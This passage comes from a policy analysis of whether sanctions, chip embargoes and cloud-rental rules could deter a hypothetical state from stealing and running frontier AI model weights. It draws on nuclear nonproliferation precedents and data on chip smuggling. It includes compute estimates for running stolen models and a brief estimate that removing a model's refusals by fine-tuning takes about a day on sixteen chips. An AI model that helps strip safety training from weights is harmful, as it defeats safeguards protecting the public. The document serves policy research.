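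They do not dispute that threats often work. But deterrence by threat assumes that the thief estimates p with some care. If governments do not, it is much harder to explain why past threats worked or to predict whether a new one would deter the theft of model weights.

### The nuclear programmes that never began

Nuclear weapons offer a closer comparison, because states can decide whether to start a programme when the threat of sanctions already exists. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examines whether American sanctions kept states from seeking nuclear weapons. It combines a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

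A change in US policy in the late 1970s allows a before-and-after test of whether the threat of sanctions deters states from seeking nuclear weapons. Until then, the United States did not consistently punish states that sought them. From 1976, Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology outside international safeguards, which made the threat believable. If the threat worked, it should have had the most effect on states that relied heavily on the United States for their economy and security.

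Miller finds that since the late 1970s, states with much to lose from a break with Washington have generally not started nuclear weapons programmes. Those that did start have been insulated, inward-looking regimes, and sanctions have then done little to stop them. In Miller's later book, sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases (about 14%) once a programme was under way. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of that book, Matthew Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions to judging a speed limit, which requires looking at the drivers who keep to it as well as the number of tickets.

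South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions because both gave in to pressure after starting nuclear weapons programmes. Each depended on American protection and had begun before Congress acted, so neither had expected to be punished. In 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plutonium separation plant after Washington threatened the financing of its civilian reactors and the alliance itself. Miller argues that sanctions can stop a running programme when they are unexpected or worse than the target expected. Once governments expect sanctions, the only ones that still start a programme are those already willing to bear them.

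The reviewers fairly object that other things changed at about the same time. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970, and after India's first nuclear test in 1974 the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict what they sold. Julia Macdonald notes that it is hard to separate the effect of American threats from that of such controls. If the suppliers' controls had most of the effect, the nuclear record is better evidence for denial than for deterrence.

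Miller partly answers this objection. The link between dependence and restraint holds after controlling for treaty membership. If export controls alone explained the restraint, they should also have stopped isolated states at least as often as dependent ones, yet the isolated states were the ones that kept trying. But dependent states also relied more on Western suppliers, which weakens this second argument.

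Andrew Coe, another reviewer, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A state can more easily ignore a threat from one superpower if the other will help it. For AI, this suggests that a coalition including both the United States and China could deter theft far more effectively than either could alone.

Highsmith (2023) observes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner's government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. This is consistent with successful deterrence, although most American partners may simply not have wanted a bomb. But by September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, President Bush had waived the last of the sanctions imposed for the 1998 tests. A government that expects the United States to need its help can reasonably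 lower its estimate of p.

Theft of model weights is harder to deter with sanctions than the building of nuclear weapons, for two reasons. A bomb programme takes years and usually needs large buildings, so outsiders have time to notice it and repeat the threat. A thief can copy a model in hours after months of quiet preparation, and the victim may never find out. The dependent states in Miller's study also risked losing more than trade, so economic sanctions alone would be a smaller threat. Some of those states had American troops on their soil, and the fear of losing them may have accounted for much of the deterrence.

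### The 2015 pledge between Obama and Xi

The closest precedent for deterring technology theft involves China. American officials had complained for years that Chinese military hackers were stealing designs and business plans to help Chinese companies. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with such thefts, knowing that China would not hand them over. In April 2015 President Obama added the threat of sanctions by signing Executive Order 13694.

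At the end of August 2015, *The Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies, possibly within weeks. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington on a state visit in late September, and he sent the Communist Party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead for several days of talks. On September 25 the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. Obama did not impose the sanctions.

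Intrusions did fall. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and counted 60 break-ins by them in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. This is the best case available to supporters of deterrence, because a credible threat against companies with foreign business seems to have changed a great power's conduct in less than a month, without the United States having to punish anyone.

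The dates do not fit that story very well, because FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the threat and the pledge. The indictments might have contributed. Xi was also reorganising the army, bringing its hackers under central control and cracking down on corruption, which made it riskier for officers to steal secrets on the side for paying companies. FireEye thought several of these causes had worked together.

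Some of the fall may also have been because break-ins became harder to detect. China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, took over much of the work from the army, and its hackers were better at avoiding notice. Security companies can count only the break-ins they detect, so they may have missed more of them. CrowdStrike, another American company, reported that hackers it linked to China's government had tried to get into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the next day.

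Whatever the pledge achieved did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men it accused of working with the Ministry of State Security to steal data from dozens of companies. By then the United States had put tariffs on a large share of Chinese exports, partly because of cyber theft. There are two possible explanations, which could both be true. China may have cheated and been punished with tariffs, or it may have had less reason to keep the pledge once it was being penalized anyway, which would be the assurance problem that Miller describes.

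The threat of sanctions probably produced the pledge, because little else explains Meng's hurried trip. It may also have prolonged a decline that began before the threat was made. The pledge, like the G20 promise two months later, covered only theft for commercial advantage. It did not forbid spying like the hack, discovered earlier in 2015, that took the personnel records of about 22 million people from the US federal government. American officials privately blamed China for that hack.

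### States with enough to lose

The evidence for deterrence comes mostly from states with a lot to lose. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear power stations are no more likely than others to seek the bomb, even though the technology should help them build one. Nuclear power programmes attract monitoring that can reveal a weapons project, and they give a government more to lose from sanctions.

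An AI industry could have a similar effect. A trading state might sell $200 billion of goods a year to members of an AI coalition, rent their cloud computers and hope to attract their investors. Sanctions that cut those exports by only 5% would cost it $10 billion in the first year, double the $5 billion needed in the earlier example. If the state can also buy access to a frontier model at an ordinary price, it gains little by stealing one, so even a modest chance of punishment should deter it.

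Tarvia sells its coal to two neighbours outside the coalition. Suppose its trade with the members is worth $300 million a year. Even if they ended all of it for a decade, Tarvia would lose $3 billion in sales, well short of $5 billion. It also has more reason to steal, since nobody will sell it a frontier model. A threat of sanctions is therefore most likely to deter the states that are least tempted to steal, and the coalition would need some other way to deal with the rest.

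## The case that sanctions work by withholding chips

Withholding the chips that a stolen model needs could work even on a government that does not fear sanctions. Coalition members could refuse chips to every non-member before any theft, so they would not have to prove that one had occurred.

The argument depends on hardware being much harder to copy than software. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, though only at the right chokepoints. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and thinks governments could enforce them because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing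 the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep a more important advantage because it owned far more chips, and better ones.

### How many chips a stolen model needs

Tarvia's stolen model takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it. MIRI's draft agreement allows sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, so even a state that obeyed the draft could run one copy.

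Thirteen chips would have only 40 gigabytes left after loading the weights. The chips also need memory for a record of the text the model has read and written so far, and this record grows large when an AI agent works through a long task by itself. Sixteen chips have 1,280 gigabytes in all, which leaves 280 after the weights. If each agent needs 20 gigabytes, that is enough for 14 agents sharing one copy of the model.

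The chips may have to read almost everything in their memory to generate the next token for every agent. An H100 can do that about 42 times a second. If it reaches half that rate in practice, each agent generates about 20 tokens a second, and the 14 agents together produce about 18 million words a day.

To run 10,000 agents, Tarvia would need fewer chips if it connected them in larger groups, because each group needs only one copy of the weights. A group of 64 chips has 5,120 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 4,120 after the weights, enough for 206 agents. Tarvia would need 49 groups, or 3,136 chips, which would cost about $98 million at the 2025 price of $500,000 for sixteen.

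The result depends heavily on how much memory each agent needs. At 5 gigabytes the total falls to about 830 chips, and at 50 it rises to about 7,800. DeepSeek's figures suggest the total could be lower still. In February 2025 the company disclosed that an average of about 1,800 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, had generated 168 billion tokens in a day. Each user received about 20 tokens a second, so each chip served about 50 conversations at a time, and 10,000 conversations would have needed about 200 chips. DeepSeek's model was smaller than Tarvia's and most chats are shorter than an agent's task, so 200 is probably too low, but the coalition could not safely assume that Tarvia would need thousands.

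Chip limits can also be based on the wrong measure. Regulators usually compare chips by arithmetic speed, but running a model depends more on memory. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but 144 gigabytes of memory. A limit based on speed would count 32 of them as 16 H100s, but they could hold the model and the records of about 180 agents, compared with 14 on the 16 H100s.

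Removing the model's refusals would take little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in about 26 hours at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. (Tarvia would probably train a small add-on and leave the original weights alone, because adjusting all of them takes several times more memory.)

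Building a better successor takes far more computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and that experts expect such projects to need perhaps millions by 2030. If a new frontier model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Tarvia's 3,136 chips would need more than twelve years to train it.

| What Tarvia wants to do | H100s needed | Could a chip embargo stop it? |
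|---|---|---|
| Run 14 agents | 16 | No |
| Remove the model's refusals | 16 for about a day | No |
| Run 10,000 agents | About 3,000 (perhaps 200 to 8,000) | Only if very few chips leak |
| Train a successor within a year | About 40,000 | Probably |

A chip embargo cannot prevent uses that need only a few good answers, and therefore few chips, such as help with designing a weapon or finding a serious flaw in widely used software. These include some of the most dangerous uses. An embargo can limit uses that depend on volume, such as attacking thousands of networks at once, reading a whole population's messages or doing large-scale AI research.

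### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nevertheless brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one.) The central estimate, about a third of China's total, is 660,000. Tarvia could run its 10,000 agents with less than 0.5% of that.

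Epoch AI reached these figures in two ways. One started from chips that had gone missing from lawful supply chains, according to indictments and press investigations, and the other from the number of grey-market sellers in China and how much each sold. The public allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but courts have not yet tested most of them. The estimates are uncertain mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%.

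Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

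Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The smuggling seems to be growing. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000.

Nvidia long maintained that nobody was smuggling its most advanced chips into China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smuggling was happening, his first public admission, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, at least five months later.

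Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, also told the senators that Nvidia had developed a system to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop" it. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. That may well be true, but it does little to reassure a coalition, because smugglers pose as honest customers.

China might be an unusually hard country to cut off, because it has rich buyers, busy ports and a huge electronics industry. But Russia also kept importing chips after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the United States, the European Union, Japan and others banned most chip sales to it. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $2.5 billion of semiconductor products in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021. According to Russian customs data obtained by Bloomberg, American and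 European companies had made more than half of the chips Russia imported in the first nine months of 2023. Many came through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

The controls made these goods more expensive. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while the prices it charged other countries for similar goods rose by 9%. Epoch AI suggests similar mark-ups for smuggled AI chips in China. At an 87% mark-up, a fixed budget buys about half as much. Tarvia's 3,136 chips would cost $183 million instead of $98 million, which a poor country would struggle to pay, though an army that wanted the chips badly could afford it.

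Most of the chips Russia needed for its missiles and drones were cheap, ordinary ones that thousands of shops sell. AI chips should be easier to control because few companies make them and they usually travel in large, expensive servers. But Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Each server holds eight AI chips, so the shipments would have contained nearly 8,900, almost three times as many as Tarvia would need.

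### Computers rented abroad

Tarvia would not need to import chips if a company abroad rented it access to them. Chinese developers have rented chips this way on a large scale, and American rules generally allowed it until November 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly all the compute left for commercial rent after the leading American laboratories take their share, and King thinks the lower figure is closer to the truth. Even the lower figure would match Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling.

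The Information reported that the Chinese company Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips by renting, and used that access to train its Kimi K3 model (summarised in Parekh 2026, *AI*). Renting is riskier for a thief than for an ordinary developer because the thief must upload the stolen weights to somebody else's machines, but a cloud company may have no reason to check which model a customer is running.

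On November 19, 2026, the United States began to close this route with a new rule. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export limits. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal to rent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh.

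The rule hinders the training of large models much more than the use of a stolen one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. If Tarvia were on the list of embargoed countries, it could rent 700 H100s in each of five unconnected data centres and run all 10,000 agents without reaching the threshold at any site. Broader American sanctions already forbid most such dealings with North Korea and Iran at any size, so they would have to rent through front companies.

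The same rule formally abolished an export control on model weights that the Biden administration had announced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. American export policy now relies even more on controlling chips.

### What China, North Korea and Iran already have

China has far more than enough chips to run a stolen model. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images of its cooling equipment. They worked out how much heat the equipment could remove, then how much power the computers could draw, and then how many chips Huawei could have installed. They estimated about 113,000 working Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000.

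That one site could run about 250,000 agents, by the arithmetic used for Tarvia. It is among the largest in China, yet it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. If both sites ran the same stolen model, the American one could run about fourteen times as many agents. Chip controls can give the United States that kind of numerical advantage, which matters when attackers and defenders compete over computer networks, but they cannot stop China from using the model.

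There is no reliable public count of AI chips in North Korea or Iran. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

The UN Security Council banned sales of electrical equipment to North Korea in 2017, and papers by North Korean researchers suggest that some use consumer graphics cards. Forty-two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each could just hold Tarvia's model and run it, though slowly. Electricity would not be a serious obstacle. South Korean estimates put the North's output at roughly 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of nearly three gigawatts. A cluster of 3,136 H100s would draw about five megawatts with cooling, less than 0.2 percent of that average.

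Iran has a larger technology sector and several universities that do AI research. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with an announced speed of 0.56 petaflops (560 trillion operations a second). If that figure refers to the high-precision arithmetic usually used to rate scientific computers, sixteen H100s would roughly match it. Iran may have bought more capable hardware since then through middlemen, as Russia has. The public evidence suggests that both countries could run a few copies of a stolen model, but does not show whether either could run thousands of agents.

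### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The main objection to chip controls is that they encourage adaptations that make them less effective over time. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, argues that Chinese firms have adapted to the shortage, for example by processing more users' requests together and by splitting the work of running a model between different machines. Both techniques reduce the number of chips needed to serve a given number of users, so they would also help a thief run a stolen model. The controls also give Beijing a strong reason to build its own supply. China has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones, according to *The New York Times* as summarised by Parekh.

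China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before the 2022 export controls. The controls probably made that goal more urgent, but they also made it harder to achieve. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, much of it from stockpiles that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. China still makes very little of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, and that its share could stay around 1% through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese fast memory alone.

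CFR, an American think tank, goes further, claiming that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, since a hundred times Huawei's estimated 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's. The more modest reply is convincing enough, because Huawei is unlikely to catch up this decade.

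But Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is about 280 times what Tarvia would need for its 10,000 agents, so even a small share of it would undo an American embargo. Huawei has few chips to spare at present. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If that shortage ends, an embargo on Tarvia would depend on China's willingness to restrict its own exports. MIRI's draft would require this, but no agreement now in force does.

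## The case that sanctions are too weak or do harm

Sceptics doubt that threats of sanctions or a chip embargo would help much against the governments most determined to steal a model, even if threats deter some trading states and an embargo limits how widely a thief can use a model. They argue that governments will endure great economic pain for aims they consider vital, and that advanced AI may be such an aim. If so, economic penalties will not decide whether a government steals a model or gives up one it has stolen. Some add that the penalties make theft more attractive and hurt people who had no part in it.

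### How much pain governments will endure

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) reports that the sanctions cut Iraq's national product by 48% for more than five years and that Saddam Hussein's government still did not give in.

Pape, a political scientist, thinks nationalism explains much of this endurance, because people often rally behind even an unpopular government when foreigners pressure it. Governments also find substitutes, other suppliers and smugglers, and they can shift the hardship onto people without political power. Under the sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), black people's incomes fell while white people's standard of living rose. Tarvia could likewise cut off electricity to its towns while keeping the army's computers running.

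Pape also re-examined the survey by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, who had counted 40 successes among 115 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 1990. He accepted five of the 40 as successes.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, a threat of force or a foreign-backed coup decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| The dispute was commercial, not political | 6 |
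| The evidence does not settle the cause | 3 |
| Sanctions worked | 5 |

Pape considers three of the five trivial. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners, Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel, and El Salvador agreed not to free three men convicted of murdering Americans. In the fourth, Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China after India partly closed the border.

The fifth is South Korea's cancelled plutonium plant. It is the closest parallel to AI because outside pressure stopped a government from acquiring a dangerous technology, but Pape counted it only because he lacked firm evidence for another explanation. He rejected the similar case of Taiwan, which promised in 1976 to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel and then continued.

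Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott scored each case out of four for the result and for how much sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A product of nine or more counted as a success, so a case would pass if the aim was partly achieved and sanctions contributed modestly (3 × 3). Pape required the target to make a significant concession that nothing else explained better. In Rhodesia, for example, he credited the guerrilla war with ending white rule.

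In a reply published alongside Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998), Elliott said that the survey measured whether sanctions contributed to the outcome, not whether they caused it. This is a fair defence of the survey, but a coalition that hopes to avoid using force needs to know how well sanctions work without it.

The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 204 observations and again finds that 34% were at least partly successful. It calls the claim that sanctions never work "demonstrably wrong". The success rate was 51% for modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30% for major changes of policy.

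In the same data, sanctions succeeded only 19% of the time when relations were already antagonistic, and seven of the nine successes also involved force or the threat of it. Nine successes at that rate imply about 47 cases, so sanctions succeeded without force or the threat of it in about 4% of them, close to Pape's figure for sanctions in general. Autocracies also gave in less often than democracies (28% against 47%).

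Results from the newer Global Sanctions Database are more encouraging: governments at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals, the New York Times (2022) reported. But the researchers counted whether a goal was met, which does not show that sanctions were the reason.

Researchers also disagree about whether harsher sanctions work better. Pape found no significant link between the target's losses and whether sanctions succeeded. Of the eight cases with the heaviest losses, only Nepal was a clear success. But with only five successes in the 85 cases Pape considered valid, a statistical test could easily miss a real effect. Hufbauer and colleagues, using more cases, found that the cost to the target was one of the better predictors of success, and Bapat and colleagues later found the same. Economic pain does seem to matter, but the record gives little reason to expect it to move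 a hostile government on something it considers vital.

### Whether a stolen model would be vital

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Its proponents assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman say this would require superintelligence to undermine other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government that expected a rival to gain such power would see its own survival at stake. It would fear that more than any trade embargo, and might well try to steal the weights to keep up.

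This is an extreme case. Katzke and Futerman point out that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved in a sudden leap, because gradual progress would give other states time to catch up. A stolen copy also cannot put the thief ahead of a developer that has the same model and more chips. It could restore equality, which a frightened government might value almost as much as a lead. The sceptics' argument is strong for a state that fears domination, but much weaker for one that wants better commercial software or more productive hackers, because that state has much less at stake.

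### What sanctions can do to a government that will not give in

Sanctions may limit what a government can do even if it will never give in. Drezner observes that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors throughout the 1990s, but that sanctions were quite effective in denying Iraq the ability to develop weapons of mass destruction.

Pape's count does not cover this use of sanctions. It excludes strategic embargoes, which withhold particular goods from an enemy's armed forces, because such embargoes do not aim to change the enemy's policy. An embargo on AI chips is a strategic embargo. A review of Agathe Demarais's book *Backfire* in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs* similarly objects that critics who look only for concessions ignore the containment of the target and threats that succeed before anyone imposes sanctions.

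Iraq is an imperfect precedent for model theft because it still needed materials and equipment to build its weapons, while a state with stolen weights already has the part that is hardest to make.

### How sanctions could encourage theft

Sanctions can also give a government new reasons to steal. Suppose Tarvia earns $1 billion a year from legal exports, and its hackers steal another $200 million. If secondary sanctions cut the exports to $400 million, the thefts rise from a sixth to a third of its foreign income. The government then has good reason to train more hackers and to turn the stolen model from military research to robbing banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

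One reply is that a government willing to rob banks would do so even without sanctions, as North Korea's long record of theft suggests, and that financial sanctions make stolen money harder to spend. This is partly convincing. The risk that sanctions will encourage theft is greater with a ban on Tarvia's coal than with a chip embargo, because only the ban reduces its income from coal.

Sanctions may also cut off contacts that governments could use to negotiate restraint. In a study of earlier cases, Michael Chaitkin found that sanctions typically succeed by leading to an agreement, which requires dialogue. American and British demands for "full compliance" from Iraq led to an impasse because Saddam Hussein believed he could not comply without losing respect and power. A demand that Tarvia delete every copy of a model could fail in the same way.

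But governments can and often do talk to states they are sanctioning. CNAS (2016) argued that diplomacy would work poorly without coercive leverage. The danger Chaitkin describes comes mostly from demanding complete surrender and offering nothing in return. A coalition could instead offer to lift some sanctions if Tarvia let inspectors see its chips.

### Harm to civilians

Pape cited an estimate that as many as 567,000 Iraqi children may have died because of the sanctions, compared with about 45,000 soldiers and civilians in the 1991 war. The estimate came from a 1995 survey in Baghdad, and later research has undermined it. In 2017 the researchers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that child deaths had not risen greatly after 1990, and that Iraq's government had manipulated a later survey that seemed to show a large rise.

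Despite the doubts about Iraq, there is other evidence that sanctions do harm. Using data from 152 countries over fifty years, Francisco Rodríguez and two colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025 that sanctions imposed without UN authority were associated with roughly 560,000 deaths a year. They found no clear effect for UN sanctions. Countries under sanctions often also have wars or badly run economies. The researchers tried to account for this, but nobody can be sure how many of the deaths the sanctions caused.

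The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, calls sanctions "impractical and morally destructive but politically convenient". It wants Congress to let the people affected challenge sanctions in court and to make it harder for presidents to impose them indefinitely. *More Ethical than Not* (1999), a reply to the philosopher Joy Gordon's moral criticism of sanctions, argues that they are not always unethical and that their worst results come from poor design and implementation.

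How much sanctions over a stolen model hurt civilians depends heavily on their design. Refusing to sell Tarvia AI chips would hardly affect the price of bread, but banning its coal would put miners out of work. Broad financial sanctions can also do unintended harm, because foreign banks may refuse even lawful payments for food and medicine to avoid the risk of a fine. A coalition worried about civilians should therefore prefer the chip embargo, but that embargo also puts the least pressure on Tarvia's government to give up a model it can already run.

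### What sceptics would do instead

A poor success rate is not enough reason to abandon sanctions, because the alternatives may be worse. Baldwin argues in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that governments need to compare the likely effects and costs of sanctions with those of other policies, including force.

Better security at AI companies would harm no civilians, and it works against any thief without anyone having to prove who attacked. But it cannot recover weights that have already been stolen, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could keep out every spy. Even the secret Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They also warn that in a race to superintelligence, good security could provoke a war, because rivals that cannot keep pace by stealing the work may attack the project before it is finished. That danger should be much smaller if an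 agreement has stopped the race, since rivals would have less to fear.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), put more weight on the threat of sabotage. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI.) They argue that any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect rivals to disrupt its project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres, and that fear of this would discourage every state from trying. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want tighter control of chips and weights.

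The threat of attack is better suited to deterring a huge training project than a theft. Satellites can see a large data centre but not sixteen chips in a small room. An attack that destroys the chips may also leave copies of the weights intact.

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, allows force as a last resort. Except in an emergency, members would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them with military force. It would have to say publicly what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change the government.

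These powers apply to attempts to develop or deploy superintelligence, so they might not cover a stolen model that falls short of it. Members would also promise not to treat such an attack on one of them as an act of aggression. Tarvia, as a non-member, would not have made that promise, and neither would an ally with nuclear weapons.

Under Baldwin's approach, the choice between sanctions and a military strike depends heavily on the risk of war. Suppose that stopping Tarvia from using the model is worth $100 billion to the coalition. Sanctions have a 15% chance of succeeding and cost $5 billion, for an expected net gain of $10 billion. A strike has a 60% chance of succeeding, for an expected benefit of $60 billion, but might start a war that costs $2 trillion. If the chance of war is 5%, its expected cost is $100 billion, and the strike has an expected net loss of $40 billion. The strike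 does better than sanctions only if the chance of war is below 2.5%.

A coalition that feared a much greater disaster would reach a different answer. If stopping the model were worth $1 trillion, the expected net gain would be $145 billion for sanctions and $500 billion for the strike, even with a 5% chance of war. This helps explain why MIRI's researchers, who fear human extinction, accept military action that most governments would consider reckless. But if a copy of the weights survived, the strike could start a war without removing the danger.

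Another approach is to give outsiders a reason to join. Under MIRI's draft, members could buy AI chips and keep using existing models under inspection. Scher and colleagues suggest that, besides refusing chips to non-members, members could stop renting them computers or letting them use models online. Similarly, under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons can get help with nuclear energy.

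India, which never joined that treaty, showed the risk of such offers when it made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Monitoring AI may be harder still. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether somebody is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. An offer of safe, monitored AI would probably satisfy a government that wants better hospitals or a software industry, but Tarvia's army wants a model for hacking, which no responsible supplier would offer.

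Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about cooperation because they think a race to superintelligence would endanger even the winner, through war, loss of control over the AI or the collapse of its own political system. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the others to do the same. In their example, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

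Let r be the chance that the other state will hold back. Holding back is worth 10r on average, and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. Holding back is better whenever r is above one ninth, about 11%. States that understood the danger this well would need little punishment to make them hold back. They would mainly need a way to check on one another, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasise verification.

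The calculation changes if a state can steal a finished model that its developer has already learned to control, because the state avoids much of the danger of building one. If stealing while everyone else holds back is worth 12 points instead of 2, the state does better by stealing even if it trusts the others completely. To deter it, the others would have to impose an expected penalty of more than 2 points.

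## Whether theft, use and deletion can be proved in time

The expected penalty depends on what other governments can prove and how soon. To punish Tarvia, a coalition needs evidence that Tarvia took the weights. Knowing whether and where the model is running helps the coalition limit what Tarvia does with it. Before lifting sanctions, the coalition has to believe that Tarvia has stopped using the model. Governments are fairly good at identifying hackers, but slow. They are much less likely to detect a stolen model in use, and they have almost no chance of confirming that a thief has deleted it.

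### Who took the weights

Investigators identify state hackers by combining clues, such as code and servers the hackers have used before, the hours they work, and what intelligence agencies learn by spying on them. No single clue is conclusive, because hackers can imitate one another. In February 2018, Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software disguised to look North Korean. In October 2020, 32 months later, the United States charged Russian officers over the attack.

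The delays below run from the day a hack became public to the day a government formally blamed another state or charged its officers.

| Hack | Became public | Who was blamed, and when | Delay | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | North Korea, December 19, 2014 | 25 days | FBI: "enough information to conclude" |
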